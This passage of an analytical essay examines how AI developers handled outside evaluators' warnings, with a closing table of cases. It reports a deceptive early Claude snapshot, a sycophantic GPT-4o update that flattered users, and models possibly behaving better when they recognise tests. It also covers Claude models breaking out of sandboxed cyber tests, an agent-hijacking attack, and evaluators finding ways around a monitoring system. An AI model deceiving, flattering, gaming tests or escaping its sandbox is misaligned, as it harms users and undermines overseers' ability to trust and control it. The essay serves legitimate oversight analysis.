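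Anthropic has a better defence on the question of acceptable risk. Apollo didn't think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, so its advice depended partly on how much deception a developer should tolerate in a model that can't yet do much with it. An evaluator has no special authority on that question. Apollo's advice also had no special role in the release process Anthropic described, which focused on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous capabilities. The broader alignment assessment, which included Apollo's work, was a first attempt.

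Apollo's advice also covered internal use. Anthropic said it had reviewed "actual internal and external pilot usage" for its assessment, but it didn't specify there which snapshots people had used or when. If staff kept using the early snapshot after Apollo's warning, Anthropic overrode the advice on internal use, even if it followed the advice on public release.

### OpenAI's testers and forecasters

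OpenAI clearly set aside a warning in April 2025, but the warning came from its own staff. On 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI went ahead with the release, and later called this the wrong decision. It described the people who do this kind of testing as internal experts, so this isn't a case of a developer overriding an outside evaluator.

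The episode does show how a company can misjudge the evidence on each side. Many people enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model was about as likely as a good one to succeed in the trial. Success therefore had a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence of whether the model was sycophantic. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so the testers' unease was probably the most relevant evidence it had. But impressions are easy to dismiss when the opposing evidence is numerical. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

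Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how the details of the release might speed up competition between AI developers. According to the GPT-4 system card, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the release more quietly would each reduce this acceleration. OpenAI released the model without waiting six months.

This was an override only if a forecast counts as advice. The forecasters had predicted the effect of a delay, and OpenAI could accept their prediction but still think the benefits of an earlier release were greater. An evaluator that wants its view to count as an objection should therefore recommend a course of action as well as predict what will happen.

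### Gemini 2.5 Pro

A developer doesn't have to override an evaluator if it releases the model before the evaluator sees it. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. In August, Time magazine reported that Google had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after this release. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

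Google said it was keeping its promises. At Seoul, companies had agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", a phrase that gives them a lot of discretion. The institute didn't publish an objection to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there is no evidence that Google ignored one. But the institute had no chance to object before the public could use the model.

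A late verdict can still limit the damage if the developer is willing to withdraw the model. Suppose the leaders in the running example release every model immediately and withdraw any that the evaluator objects to, and that half of the harm or benefit from each model comes before the verdict. Their average loss is then 6.9 units per model, compared with 3.8 if they had the verdict before release, not counting any loss from the delay. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, it can't withdraw the model because other people will have copies.

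### METR's reviews after release

METR has reviewed the written arguments in several of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews also came too late to stop a release, because the models were already in use. In its 2026 reviews so far, METR has accepted all of Anthropic's conclusions about the overall level of risk but has often criticised the arguments behind them.

The March 2026 review concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released the month before. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused largely by the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly worried that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised that it was being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and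 suspected there was more.

METR's second review, in May, was harsher. It covered the claim in Anthropic's February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

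Small surveys can be less reassuring than they look. If 15 randomly chosen employees all said, correctly, that a model couldn't do their job, the model might still be able to do the jobs of up to 18% of all employees, at the usual 5% significance level. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it, which Anthropic's argument had missed.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. So Anthropic's conclusion held up, but the report alone would not have given an overseer deciding in February an adequate argument for it.

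In its March review, METR also counted experience after release as evidence, saying it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That experience is much better evidence about what a model can do than about whether it is hiding something. In the running example, where one unsafe model in ten causes a disaster, a period without a disaster after an objection lowers the chance of danger only from 30.8% to 28.6%. An ability to automate research would be harder to miss, because thousands of users would be looking for it. If there was a 90% chance that somebody would have demonstrated this ability by May if the model had it, the lack of any demonstration divides the odds that it did by ten.

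Anthropic responded to both of METR's reviews. In early March it sent METR a revised version of its February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. During the second review, it answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report it covered, according to METR, and prepared changes to the public version. METR reviewed the original and revised versions of each report and recommended that readers use its review of the original. Otherwise, the public might have seen only a corrected report and a milder review, and concluded that METR had found little to criticise.

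Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and their conclusions didn't change while Anthropic reviewed the draft. Mowshowitz summarized this review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

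By August 2026, some of METR's earlier criticism seems to have influenced Anthropic, or at least Anthropic had come to share it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from that month, listed among the limitations of its argument that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, which had been METR's main worry in March. The report also addressed the partial speeding up of research that METR had called a gap in May. Anthropic had its own reasons to study both, so it may have done so without METR's encouragement.

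### The warning threshold

METR's most serious disagreement with Anthropic concerned a threshold in the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this threshold when two conditions hold. First, it must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other resources.

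According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans, by the time it reaches the threshold, to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. Reaching the threshold doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely, but a late or mistaken judgement about it could delay those protections.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. METR read a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and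 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its 5 November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It added that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. The two conclusions are compatible because a warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it while the risk is still low.

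Anthropic's public statement was probably defensible as a best guess, but these measurements are too uncertain for an estimate of 1.97 to rule out a true value of 2. An overseer who wants a warning should care about the chance that the company has crossed the threshold, which only the private version included. A board that had seen only the public version would have had less reason to prepare.

The review was also slow. METR published it 16 weeks after the date it was judging. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks used to. The verdict could still be useful, since the company could still adopt the protections, but a retrospective review gives poor warning when it measures how fast models are improving.

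Anthropic moved towards METR's view in its replies but did not fully accept it. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed the same week as the review, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted by Cotra. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that the company's own report, due within weeks, would cover new steps to strengthen its safety and security practices and where the company stood against its policy.

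The phrase "may imminently meet" implies that Anthropic didn't think it had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of the public version and the policy. The dispute is partly about who interprets the rule. Anthropic wrote the threshold, measures its own progress and decides whether it has crossed it, so METR can publish a different reading but can't trigger the protections.

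### When developers acted on outside findings

Developers respond fastest when an evaluator finds something specific that their engineers can confirm. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day of the report. OpenAI was again responding to specific findings its engineers could confirm when it later repaired its monitoring system, after METR and Redwood Research had found ways around it.

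OpenAI could easily accept these findings because repairs cost little and left its product on sale. Its acceptance doesn't show how it would respond to an evaluator that wanted it to give up months of revenue.

A developer may also learn something from an outside evaluation before the evaluator reaches a verdict. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff preparing transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January.

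Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases of similar or greater severity. METR didn't need to object for Anthropic to notice that its records were incomplete. Having to hand them over to an outsider was enough, although Anthropic might have found the missing set anyway.

It is much harder to find a public case of a leading developer cancelling or postponing a release on an outside evaluator's advice. Developers do sometimes hold models back. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Before then, only a limited set of partners could use them, to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

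Amodei said the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. He attributed it to the need for stronger safeguards, not to an outside verdict. Still, the case shows that a developer can withstand a long delay when its own leaders are convinced it is needed, which weakens the argument that competition makes it impossible to follow an evaluator's advice.

### Sorting the responses

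The table sorts the main cases by whether the developer accepted the outside verdict, overrode it, changed the model so that the verdict no longer applied, or received it too late to affect the release.

| Case | View the developer received | When it came | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research on an early Claude Opus 4 | Don't deploy this snapshot | Before release | Moot because the model changed, if Anthropic's own tests were right |
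| Forecasters on GPT-4 | A further six-month delay would reduce acceleration | Before release | Overridden, if a forecast counts as advice |
| OpenAI's testers on GPT-4o | Something seems off | Before release | Overridden, but the testers were staff |
| UK AI Security Institute on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No published objection | After release | Too late |
| METR on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Risk very low, several claims weak | After release | Too late for the release; Anthropic revised its report |
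| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Risk very low, evidence inadequate | After release | Too late for the release; Anthropic prepared changes |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Risk low, doubts about the methodology | After the August report | Too late for that report; no objection to override |
| METR on the warning threshold, November 2026 | Plausibly crossed by July | 16 weeks later | Partly accepted |
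| US government testers on ChatGPT Agent | Two security flaws | In the month of release | Accepted |

None of these cases clearly shows a developer releasing the same model that an outside evaluator had told it not to release. This is limited reassurance, since only Apollo explicitly advised against deployment. Most of the evaluators in the table either weren't asked whether the model should be released or gave their opinion after it had been.

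The classifications also depend heavily on what the developer chose to change. If Anthropic had released the snapshot Apollo tested without changing it, the release would have counted as an override. Because Anthropic altered the model first, Apollo's objection became moot, and nobody outside the company could tell how much of the original problem remained. A developer could avoid ever overriding an evaluator by requesting all outside evaluations early in training and releasing a later version each time. Early testing is still valuable because it leaves time for repairs, but evaluators should insist on also testing the version the developer intends to release.

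### The disagreements nobody sees

All of these cases are known because somebody decided to publish them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that company policies determine whether organisations like METR get access, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. A developer that expects an adverse verdict can avoid one by not inviting an evaluator.

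Even when evaluators reach a verdict, the public may not learn about it. METR published the October review without redactions, but Anthropic had the right to veto it. If Anthropic had used that right, outsiders might never have known the review existed. A review published without redactions is therefore weak evidence of how often a developer would suppress one.

Some disagreements are resolved during drafting. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible, and Anthropic released the report together with METR's review. METR (2025) had seen earlier drafts and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. This is a good way to produce an accurate report, but if Anthropic removed a claim from a draft because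 METR objected to it, readers of the final versions might see no sign of the disagreement.

Developers have an obvious reason to conceal an override, but the record may also leave out cases where a developer did what the evaluator wanted. Developers usually publish system cards when they release a model, so an objection that stopped a release may never appear in one. The hidden cases are therefore not necessarily worse than the visible ones.

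The share of overrides in the public record can be far too low or far too high, because developers may disclose overrides and followed verdicts at different rates. Suppose developers receive 100 adverse verdicts, override 50 and follow the other 50, so the true share is 50%. If they disclose 10% of the overrides and 40% of the verdicts they followed, the public sees 5 overrides among 25 cases, or 20%. If those disclosure rates are reversed, the public sees 20 overrides among 25 cases, or 80%.

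The same problem makes it unfair to compare developers by counting their public disagreements. Anthropic appears in the table more than any other company largely because it has published more about its disputes with outsiders. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the August report revealed some alarming things the company didn't have to disclose, and considered it moderately good news overall, provided Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst. A company with no public disagreements could have excellent models, lenient evaluators or a strict confidentiality agreement.

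A regulator could correct much of this by requiring developers to report every outside evaluation they commission, including those of models they never release. For each adverse verdict, developers would give the date, the model version evaluated, and what they did in response. Most of that can be public without revealing trade secrets or dangerous methods. Until a law requires such reports, evaluators could agree to publish how many adverse verdicts they gave each year and how many they later withdrew, without naming the developers. There are so few developers that readers would sometimes guess which one was involved, so some companies would probably refuse these terms.
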